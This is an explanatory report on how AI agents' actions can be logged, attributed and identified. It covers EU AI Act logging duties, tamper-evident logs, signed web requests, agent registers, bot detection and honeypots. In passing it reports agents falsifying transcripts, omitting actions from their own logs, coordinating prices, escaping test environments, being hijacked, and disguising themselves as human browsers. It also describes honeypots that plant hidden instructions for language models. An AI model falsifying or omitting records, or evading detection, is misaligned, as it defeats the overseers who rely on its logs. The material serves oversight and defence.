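The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will require some companies to keep logs. Under the original text, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article lists minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and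 the people who verified it. It sets no such list for other systems, including agents.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system while they use it. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have been enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found within eight weeks, but not for a hiring agent whose bias emerges over years.

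None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can limit the logging requirements where product law gives equal protection. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data.

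Even after 2027, many agents will remain outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. A hiring agent would probably qualify, but a personal agent that books hotels probably would not, even though the two might run on the same model. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) adds that the Act's oversight rules focus on human attention and neglect the automated logging and anomaly detection needed to control fast-moving agents.

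### Logs split among several companies

Complete records are rarely in one place. The company that builds an agent often uses a second company's model and lets customers configure the agent with tools from others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents on OpenAI models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, its customers cannot inspect the model, and neither can fully see the other's part in what the agent does. The AI Act's logging articles make each company responsible only for the logs "under their control" and do not require anyone to combine them.

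The Singapore Consensus gives that job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the different agents and tools. A shared reference, like tx-19 in Zhao's example, would make it possible to match the companies' partial records, but only if every company passes the reference on. Zhao includes an email without one, and when the firm also loses an hour of server logs, an auditor can no longer determine whether anyone approved it.

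A fallback is to recover the missing information from the text itself. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's word choice in a pattern that someone with the key can detect. With 4 to 6 agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, accuracy fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The technique can show which agent wrote a passage, but not what an agent did on a website or whether it followed a rule.

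### Customers whose providers keep nothing

No-retention contracts attract businesses that worry about trade secrets and personal data. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that several cloud providers offered such contracts, usually on condition that automated abuse checks continued. Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Some terms also let customers switch off safety filters. OpenAI's current offer also continues automated abuse checks without keeping the records.

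On a plain reading of the AI Act, a provider that stores nothing has no logs under its control to retain. The duty to retain logs would then fall on the customer that runs the agent, if its use is high-risk and its own software keeps logs. An investigator would have to approach each of these customers separately, and customers whose use is not high-risk would have no duty to retain logs.

A possible compromise is to keep the record that an action took place for longer than its content. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts the content and makes it permanently unreadable when the retention period ends, but keeps a fingerprint of the content, the decision to allow or block the action, and the order of events. After that, an authority could still establish, for example, that an agent had tried to send an email on 6 March and that a policy check had allowed it, but not what the email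 contained. This would settle some disputes about whether an action was permitted, but few about harm.

### Behaviour that looks normal step by step

Checking actions one at a time misses patterns that span several. Reading a customer's file is normal and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one straight after the other may be leaking data. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* uses rules that match sequences of actions to catch such patterns, and also to flag a colleague's request that leads to a destructive operation. A deployer can apply such rules within one run without storing anything for long, but comparing runs weeks apart requires a stored history, which a no-retention contract rules out.

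Coordination between agents is harder to detect because each agent may behave acceptably on its own. Chan and colleagues suggest that monitors watch indicators of joint behaviour, such as prices that move together when several agents are selling, and alert someone when an indicator passes a threshold. They also recommend linking an agent's logs to those of any successor that continues its work, since a user could otherwise spread a long task over several short-lived agents. Both measures work best within one deployer, because no deployer can compare its agents' prices with the instructions given to a competitor's agents.

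### Agents that can alter their own records

Many agents can write to their own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most use a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, whereas operating systems protect their logs from such changes. The danger is real, since OpenAI's agents have falsified transcripts.

Nian and colleagues rank protection against log tampering in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. An append-only log accepts new entries but no deletions. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone later edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. A signed log also lets outsiders verify the entries without trusting the company's system. Someone who controls the whole database could still rebuild a hash chain from the beginning, so the system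 in *aiAuthZ* lets the company deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside service.

These methods protect what is in the log, but they cannot reveal what the agent left out. Zhao proves this with two imagined versions of the same month. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. Whether the verdict is that every email had approval or that some email lacked it, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. The only safe verdict is that the log is not enough to tell, however good its signatures are.

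Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log for agents but states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

The remedy is a second record, written by a system that the agent cannot control and that every important action must pass through, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's example. An auditor then checks each record for actions missing from the other. For actions on other companies' sites, the second record may be the hotel's or the card network's, so outside parties are useful even when the deployer's log is excellent. One reliable counterexample can disprove a company's claim about its agents, but confirming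 the claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the second record.

Records can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to one log at the same time. Two processes silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight lost 31.32%. A gap in a log is therefore weak evidence that anyone was hiding something.

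### Alerts that nobody has time to review

Cybersecurity teams have long had more alerts than they can read. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They propose that companies monitor agents according to risk, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans gets far more scrutiny than one summarising meetings. They write that the level of monitoring currently depends on engineering budgets rather than risk.

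They also point to sampling, which network engineers use to record perhaps one packet of data in a thousand. Sampling is useful for estimating totals and trends but poor at finding rare events. A one-in-a-thousand sample of runs would almost certainly have missed the run involved in the Medicare breach.

People who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading, so asking users to approve more actions does not solve the problem either. Zhao recommends that a person approve a defined batch of actions, such as several documents for one recipient, through the authorization server. This reduces the number of decisions and creates a record that an auditor can check.

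### No common format

Companies choose which fields to log, and a missing field can cause an investigation to fail. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events it holds. For example, if the log format has no field for approvals, the log cannot show whether an agent obeyed a rule that each payment needs prior approval.

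Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that covers the model, the tools and the data an agent used, with built-in privacy limits. Several bodies are working on parts of this. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and that a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for agent audit records. These include the action but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still leave out where the data went. Zhao proposes adding those details and naming a second writer for each kind of important action.

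A fuller log format would also reveal more. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private records to people who do not need to see them. It recommends extracting from a common record only the evidence that a particular dispute requires.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about what these companies record. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 widely used agents under 45 headings each, using public information and correspondence with the developers. Ten agents show users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six show only summaries of the reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach their limit. For many agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

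Information on safety is even scarcer. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 are empty. The share of empty entries is highest for business agents (66%) and browser agents (60%), compared with 44% for chat products. Twenty-five of the 30 agents have no published internal safety results, and 23 have no information on outside testing. Anthropic's Claude Code is the only agent with information under all eight safety headings, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each have information under only one.

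The Index covers what companies publish, which may be much less than they store. OpenAI's records proved far more detailed than any public document had suggested. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and the Index omits Dots because its cut-off date was 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

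## Identifying agents through signatures, identifiers and registers

Company logs help an investigator who already knows which company to ask. In several of the 2026 incidents, the owners of the affected sites did not know which company to ask because nothing in the requests reliably showed their origin. An agent identifier would provide that information. It can be a line of text that anyone could copy, a cryptographic signature, or an entry in a public register linked to a responsible person.

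### Plain labels and signed requests

A program that requests a web page usually sends a short text, the user-agent string, that names the software. An agent can identify itself there, but any program can send any text. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even an honest agent may present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. Sites can also check the sender's internet address against a list that the agent's operator publishes. But operators often rent those addresses from a cloud company, so a match is weak evidence of who sent the request.

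Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their draft is the basis of Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF working group adopted *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) on 1 September 2026, according to its document history, so the details may still change.

Under the draft, an agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key. Along with the signature, each signed request gives the address of the published keys, the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the times when the signature starts and expires. Sites identify the operator by its web address, so it can replace its keys regularly and still be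 recognised.

### From a logged request to a user

Suppose a travel start-up's booking agent visits a hotel's website.

1. The agent asks for the page of available rooms. It signs the site's name, the page address, the time and a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
2. The hotel's server reads the address of the start-up's keys. So far this address is only a claim, since the sender chose it.
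3. The server fetches the public keys from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and picks the one that the request specifies.
4. It checks the signature and the expiry time. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the start-up's key server is down, for example, "unverified". Meunier and Major advise sites to keep these results apart, because a failed fetch reveals nothing about the sender's honesty.
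5. The hotel logs the key address, the time, the page and the nonce. It can then allow, slow down or block the start-up by that address.

Three weeks later, the hotel discovers that someone used the session to copy other guests' booking details. The investigator starts with the log entry and looks up the company behind the key address. This may take some work, because a valid signature proves only that the sender held a key published at that address, not who runs the agent or whether it had permission to do what it did.

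The investigator then asks the start-up which of its runs sent the request. All its customers' agents may sign with the same key, and dozens of runs could match the time of the request. The nonce, which is meant to stop attackers reusing a signature, would identify the run if both companies had logged it. Separate companies' logs usually lack such a shared reference. The start-up's records then link the run to an account, and the account to a name or payment card. If the customer is another business, the investigator has to ask that business the same question.

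Several of these steps can fail. The draft recommends a nonce but does not require one, and the start-up may have deleted its logs. A signature may cover only the name of the site, so anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature does not cover what the agent submits, such as text typed into a form, unless the operator adds a fingerprint of that content. This is a serious omission for a hacking investigation, since the attack code is often in the submitted text. The protocol also covers only web requests, so an agent that logs in to a server by other means leaves no signature.

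### Credentials and agent cards

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies an operator but, by design, not the user. Other designs add information about the user. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extra lines in each request that declare the agent, the user it represents and its intent. One line would carry a token tied to the user's existing account, so an agent could read a newspaper its user subscribes to without revealing who the user is.

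*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this delegated identity, and distinguishes it from the identity of the model, of the configured agent and of the program running at a given moment. A running program's credential shows that a trusted process sent a message, but not on whose authority. In a delegated credential, each hand-over should narrow the permissions, so that a sub-agent can never do more than the user allowed. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one hand-over well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. If the booking agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, the investigator may be unable to trace the third agent's actions back to the user.

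*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a research system, addresses this for messages between agents. Users hold certified keys and vouch for their own agents, and each message can be cryptographically attributed to its sender. In the paper's example, a malicious agent asks a harmless one to perform a step in writing attack code, and the harmless agent's owner could then prove where the request came from. MAGIQ also uses signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. The draft US guidance it follows would retire today's common signature types by 2035, including both types used in Web Bot Auth's worked examples. However, MAGIQ requires more central trust, since an authority must certify every user and a provider that follows the rules could still learn things about who deals with whom.

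The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a simpler addition, an agent card on which an operator can publish its identity, its agent's purpose, the rate of requests to expect and its keys. A site could then notice that an agent described as a hotel-booking assistant was sending thousands of requests a minute to a staff login page. But operators write their own cards, so a dishonest operator can misdescribe its agent.

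### Proposals for a public register

Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an operator from abandoning one key address and setting up another. Several legal scholars therefore want an authority to maintain a register. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should build three pieces of legal infrastructure, one of which is the registration and identification of autonomous agents.

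Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with an imagined case. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

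One proposed remedy is the "A-corp", a legal entity run by AIs but owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. A national registry would list its owners and public keys, so that a bank or shop could check an agent's credential in a fraction of a second. The entry could also set limits, for example by letting one agent commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, and only until a certain date. A transaction beyond those limits would fail the check.

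Arbel and colleagues argue that the law would eventually have to require agents taking economically significant actions to hold a valid registration, and businesses dealing with them to check it, as banks must check their customers. They give four reasons why market pressure alone would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with its owner. Some agents will present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer secrecy. Many ordinary businesses would also rather not ask, because checks cost money and ignorance may protect them from blame. A business that skipped the check could, for example, share liability. A milder version of the rule would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

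In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) prefers encouraging registration through incentives to making it compulsory. In his three-tier scheme, basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a legal record with defined attributes and gives deployers legal protection in return. Full registration also requires a bond to cover harm and a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach expects insurers to use these records to price risk, which would reward registration without a government mandate. He would build the register on a blockchain, whereas Arbel and colleagues think A-corps probably should not use one, because A-corps are meant to help the state tie AI actions to known people.

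*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making registration a condition of consequential economic activity for AI agents, as it already is for companies, cars on public roads and ships on international voyages. Each agent would have an entry tied to a responsible legal person from its creation, and any agent it started would be registered under that entry. An independent registrar would keep names out of the public record. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on coverage, since unregistered agents can be refused only where the other party checks.

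| Register | What is in it | What an entry records | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp registry | Companies that AIs run and people own | Owners, public keys, limits on authority | Eventually, for agents acting in public |
| Werbach's tiers | Individual agents | From a bare identifier up to a bond and dispute terms | No; legal protection is the incentive |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Agents and the data they use | A responsible legal person, not named publicly | Yes, for consequential activity |
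| EU database under the AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The system and its provider | Yes, for listed uses |

Only the EU database has a basis in law. Blycha and colleagues note that it does not cover most agents or link its entries to what systems do while running. The A-corp registry would be of limited use to a regulator that wants to know how many agents work in its sector, because it would count legal entities. Its designers consider it an advantage that nobody needs to know how many AIs each entity contains.

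### Standards and adoption

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity but has not yet produced a standard. According to an April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The United States had no federal law on AI identity. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act that would direct NIST to identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

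Singapore has moved faster on guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. Blycha and colleagues describe the framework as voluntary and say it emphasises limiting risks in advance and keeping people accountable. A separate addendum from the Cyber Security Agency covers authentication and lists identity spoofing among the threats to agents. Neither document creates a common identifier that a foreign hotel or tax office could check.

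Of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used labels resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, as a person would. Staufer and colleagues found only one agent that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. BrowserUse advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". These findings cover agents up to the end of 2025, so more may sign their requests now.

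Identification is also weak inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. When agents share keys, even a complete log might not show which agent used one.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes two Cloudflare programmes, one for registered bots and one for agents that sign their requests. The programmes could quickly spread these checks across the sites Cloudflare protects, but they also let Cloudflare decide which agents to recognise. Most web requests still carry no signature.

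### Remote ID for drones

The United States already requires most drones to identify themselves in flight. Under the Remote ID rule, adopted in January 2021 by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, these drones must broadcast a radio message with an identifying number, the time, the drone's position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot's controls. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's location, or fly only at sites the FAA has approved. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can read the message, but it does not name the pilot. The FAA's registration records link the number to an owner, and the FAA can share this information with the police.

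Drone pilots had to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule from September 2023, but the agency held off enforcement until March 2024, partly because broadcast modules were scarce. A rule requiring agents to sign their requests could run into the same problem if it took effect before the necessary software was widely available. Compliance is also hard to measure, because non-compliant drones don't broadcast an identifier. Estimating the compliance rate requires a second method of detection, such as radar, and estimating the share of agents that sign their requests would also require one.

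Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot, challenged the rule in court, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge, holding that pilots generally cannot expect privacy in the location of a drone during flight. The court did not rule out later challenges to particular uses of the data.

The comparison with drones supports one feature of the agent proposals, a public number that only an authority can link to a name. It also suggests that enforcement would be harder for agents. People can see a drone overhead, and if it broadcasts nothing, the missing broadcast is evidence of a violation. An unsigned web request looks like most other web requests, and Meunier and Major state that the absence of a signature shows neither that the sender is a machine nor that it is hiding anything. The privacy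 risks also differ. A Remote ID message reveals where a drone is during a flight, while an agent's requests may reveal what its user reads, buys and worries about.

### Agents that will not sign

Criminals have no reason to sign their requests, and an operator with something to hide can sign under a new address every week. Defenders of signatures reply that they make honest traffic easier to recognise, so security staff can concentrate on the rest. Signatures also make it harder for an attacker to pose as a known company's agent. Arbel and colleagues would also exclude unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system, making it hard for anonymous agents to spend or receive money. But agents seeking only data, such as those that broke into a statistics portal or probed a library, do not need to buy anything, so finding them requires other methods.

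Signatures could still help a good deal with careless companies, which were behind many of the known incidents. If OpenAI had signed all requests from its test environments as well as its products, the owner of the German-language wiki could have traced the visitors from the site's own logs. But an agent that escapes a test environment may also escape the system that adds the signature. Signatures could also be lost when agents reach a site through a web archive. The IETF draft allows a request to carry several signatures, so an intermediary that chose to support this could pass on the original one.

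A signature also does not prove that the signer is an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity. This matters little to an investigator, because the identifier still leads to an operator, but it would make a regulator's count of agents unreliable.

### Tracing the people behind agents

An identifier that lets an investigator trace an agent may also let companies build a profile of its user. Meunier and Major try to prevent this by forbidding keys that belong to a specific person and advising operators not to sign information that could link a user's activity across sites. A hotel and a clinic that both receive requests from OpenAI's agents would see the same company identifier, which millions of users share. The protection is much weaker for someone who runs an agent at home and signs with a personal web address, since that address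 may identify one household.

Arbel and colleagues compare registers to credit cards. A shop can check that a card is valid without learning everything the bank knows about the cardholder, and the bank reveals more only when the law requires it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that, on pages people can read anonymously, an agent should show that someone has authorised it without revealing who.

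These designs limit what websites learn, but someone still holds the link between the identifier and the person. The more reliable that link is for investigators, the more damage a leak or an unlawful search would do. Signed statements of an agent's purpose would add to the risk. If a request declares that the user wants to find a divorce lawyer, the website, and possibly its network company, learns something that a page view alone might not reveal.

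### Sites that refuse agents

Identification also makes agents easier to block. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which platforms treat agents as malicious bots and developers disguise them to get through. Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service. The head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with certain agents. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a preliminary ruling suggested that Perplexity's shopping agent needed permission from both the user and the platform. In March 2026, however, a court temporarily allowed the agent to operate on Amazon.

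An agent that identifies itself may therefore be treated worse than one that disguises itself. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia, told volunteer editors that it was an AI, and was banned. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban reasonable, since large numbers of such agents could overwhelm volunteers. But if sites usually exclude agents that identify themselves, developers will continue to label their agents as Chrome, and authorities will be able to identify fewer of them.

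Pattison and colleagues propose that users should normally have a right to send an agent wherever they may go themselves, and that agents should have to identify themselves and declare their authority. Platforms would have to disclose what they block and why. They could restrict agents only to address concrete risks such as fraud, server load or harm to other people's privacy, and only by the least restrictive means. Protecting their own competing agent would not be a valid reason.

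Platforms object that they own their servers and should not have to serve rivals. US competition law gives them considerable support, so the proposal relies mainly on new legislation. Costs are another genuine concern, as platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. A fee or a request limit would address that without a complete ban.

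Anyone who can publish a key on a website can sign requests with Web Bot Auth without asking permission, so the system itself does not favour large companies. Small operators could still be disadvantaged when a few network companies decide which signers to trust, or when a register requires a bond that a hobbyist cannot afford. If the government required identification, it would also have to ensure that small operators could obtain recognition cheaply and appeal against a refusal.

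### Stolen and shared keys

A thief who copies an operator's private key can sign as that operator. Under the draft, the operator responds by removing the key from its website, but sites that have saved a copy keep accepting it until they refresh that copy. In the draft's example a saved copy lasts a day, so the thief could impersonate the operator for up to a day after the key is removed. Meunier and Major define no faster way to cancel a key. They advise operators to limit the damage by using separate keys for separate agents and keeping signatures short-lived.

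Copied agents cause a similar problem. Avizheh and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker may clone a corrupted agent along with its keys, and that the clones may appear as distinct agents. One person would then appear to a site as many separate visitors.

Arbel and colleagues assign responsibility for misused keys in advance. Whatever someone signs with an A-corp's credential counts as the A-corp's act, even if the signer betrayed it. This makes the investigator's job easy and gives the A-corp strong reasons to guard its keys, but an innocent owner may bear the loss from a skilled theft.

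Even perfect protection of the keys would not stop an attacker from hijacking the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet could be hijacked without stealing a key. If Comet had signed its requests, the bank would have seen a valid signature from a known company.

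## Agents that do not identify themselves or run on private hardware

Many agents send no signature, appear in no register and run where no company keeps a log. Some of their operators have something to hide, and others have never set up signing. An authority can still learn about these agents from the systems they visit and from the companies that provide them with computing power, payments and other services.

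### What a website can observe

A website can record a visitor's internet address, how the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection, the browser settings that a page can read, and how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. In 2026, several research groups tested how well these signals distinguish agents from people.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where visitors could book a flight, shop and post on a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made about 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 in total. A classifier that used only browser settings reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. When it also used behaviour, it made no mistakes. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, for example, while the students' moved across the page.

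When the classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, though the combined version stayed above 0.93. The students were also a narrow sample. People who use password managers or assistive software may paste text or never touch the mouse, so a bank or tax portal would probably get more false alarms.

Identifying agents also takes time. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents with 100% accuracy on a site they controlled, but their F1 score was just above 0.6 after only three requests. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, by which time an agent fetching a single page has left.

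Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested whether common defences stop agents by putting nine decoy websites behind different protections, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant for humans) and Cloudflare's free tools. They recorded 1,383 visits from six agents and a range of simpler programs. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one agent of seven, Manus, which identifies itself. Neither team tested Cloudflare's paid service, which may do better.

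Fayolle and colleagues found cloud agents easier to recognise than local ones, because a provider runs cloud agents on near-identical machines. An agent on a user's own computer has that user's browser, settings and home internet address. The agents that no deployer oversees are therefore often the hardest for a website to spot.

*Proof-of-Agentness* describes a test with 720 visits by twelve people, six ordinary bots and three agents, in which classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. It argues that reliable detection needs large and varied data, which favours firms with a broad view of the web, such as those that handle traffic for many sites. A regulator that wanted to detect agents from outside would probably have to rely on such a firm.

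### False names and borrowed appearances

Measurements of real traffic show that an agent's stated name can be very misleading. Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots, found that in one week of October 2026 an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that this was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. A count based on names would therefore have been two and a half times the true figure.

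Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports another Cequence finding, that in 63% of visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents, the visitor was searching for keys, configuration files and similar secrets. Any bot can use those names, so the figure does not show that Perplexity was responsible.

Genuine agents can be just as hard to recognise. A personal agent launched in September began visiting a phone company's website while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and within three weeks it was sending 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day. It became recognisable after a browser update, because human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version while the agent's traffic switched almost entirely within 48 hours. This suggested that one operator was updating a whole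 fleet. The same clue would not reveal a single agent running on a home computer.

Cequence has a commercial interest in showing that names are unreliable, and it sees only its customers' sites. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a broader figure from the security company Imperva put automated programs at more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, but neither that figure nor Cloudflare's similar one counts AI agents separately.

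Cequence advises sites to judge a session by its behaviour. A visitor that only tries the sign-in page, and always fails, is abusing the site however it identifies itself. At one consumer brand, this approach blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. The approach works well for mass abuse, which repeats the same behaviour thousands of times, but a single careful intrusion gives the detector much less evidence.

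### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a network company handles 100 million sessions a day, 1% of them from agents, and one agent session in 10,000 is harmful. That makes a million agent sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others.

| Sessions that the detector checks | Number checked | Harmful agents caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
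|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 1 million | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Everyone | 100 million | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows and catches the same 99 agents. Checking everyone adds 99 million harmless sessions, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 92 hours a day for the first row and more than 8,300 for the second, a full day's work for over a thousand people. Most of the 100,000 alarms in the second row would concern people who had done nothing wrong and had not used an agent.

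The first row applies only if the company already knows which sessions are agents, and in practice it needs another detector for that. If this detector has the same error rates, it passes on 990,000 agents and 99,000 people to the harm detector. The harm detector then catches 98 harmful agents and raises about 1,090 false alarms, which is almost as good as the first row, provided the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. But if the agent detector wrongly flags 1% of people, it passes on 990,000 of them, and a site that blocked every flagged session would shut out as many customers as agents.

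No published study comes close to establishing the error rates this would require. For half of the alarms to be real when the company checks everyone, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier made no mistakes, but its test set contained only about 109 human sessions. When a test of *n* sessions produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, which is 2.8% for 109 sessions. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human sessions without an error, and showing one in a million would take about three million.

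The calculation is a strong argument against scanning all traffic for harmful agents, even with excellent tools. Detection is more useful once something else has narrowed the traffic to check, such as an attack in progress, a particular operator or a sensitive page. Its usefulness also depends on what follows an alarm. If nine alarms in a hundred are real, it is reasonable to ask all hundred visitors to confirm their identity before a payment, but not to open a police inquiry into all of them. Cequence similarly suggests that sites reserve extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to account control.

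### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a server set up only to attract intruders. It has no customers, so nearly every visitor is either an attacker or a program scanning the internet. It therefore lacks the many harmless visitors who cause most false alarms on other servers, but its operator still has to work out which intruders are AI agents.

In 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began running honeypots to detect AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes servers at ten internet addresses that looked poorly protected. The login message and the replies to common commands contained hidden instructions for language models, such as to run a made-up command. An ordinary script would ignore these instructions. A person might follow them, but would need several seconds to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents replied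 in about 1.7 seconds. The researchers counted an intruder that followed an instruction as a possible agent, and one that also did so quickly as a confirmed agent.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* project recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents in about three months. A later copy of its dashboard, which runs to December 2025, shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones, or one confirmed agent in about 5.5 million interactions. All 14 possible agents came from seven addresses.

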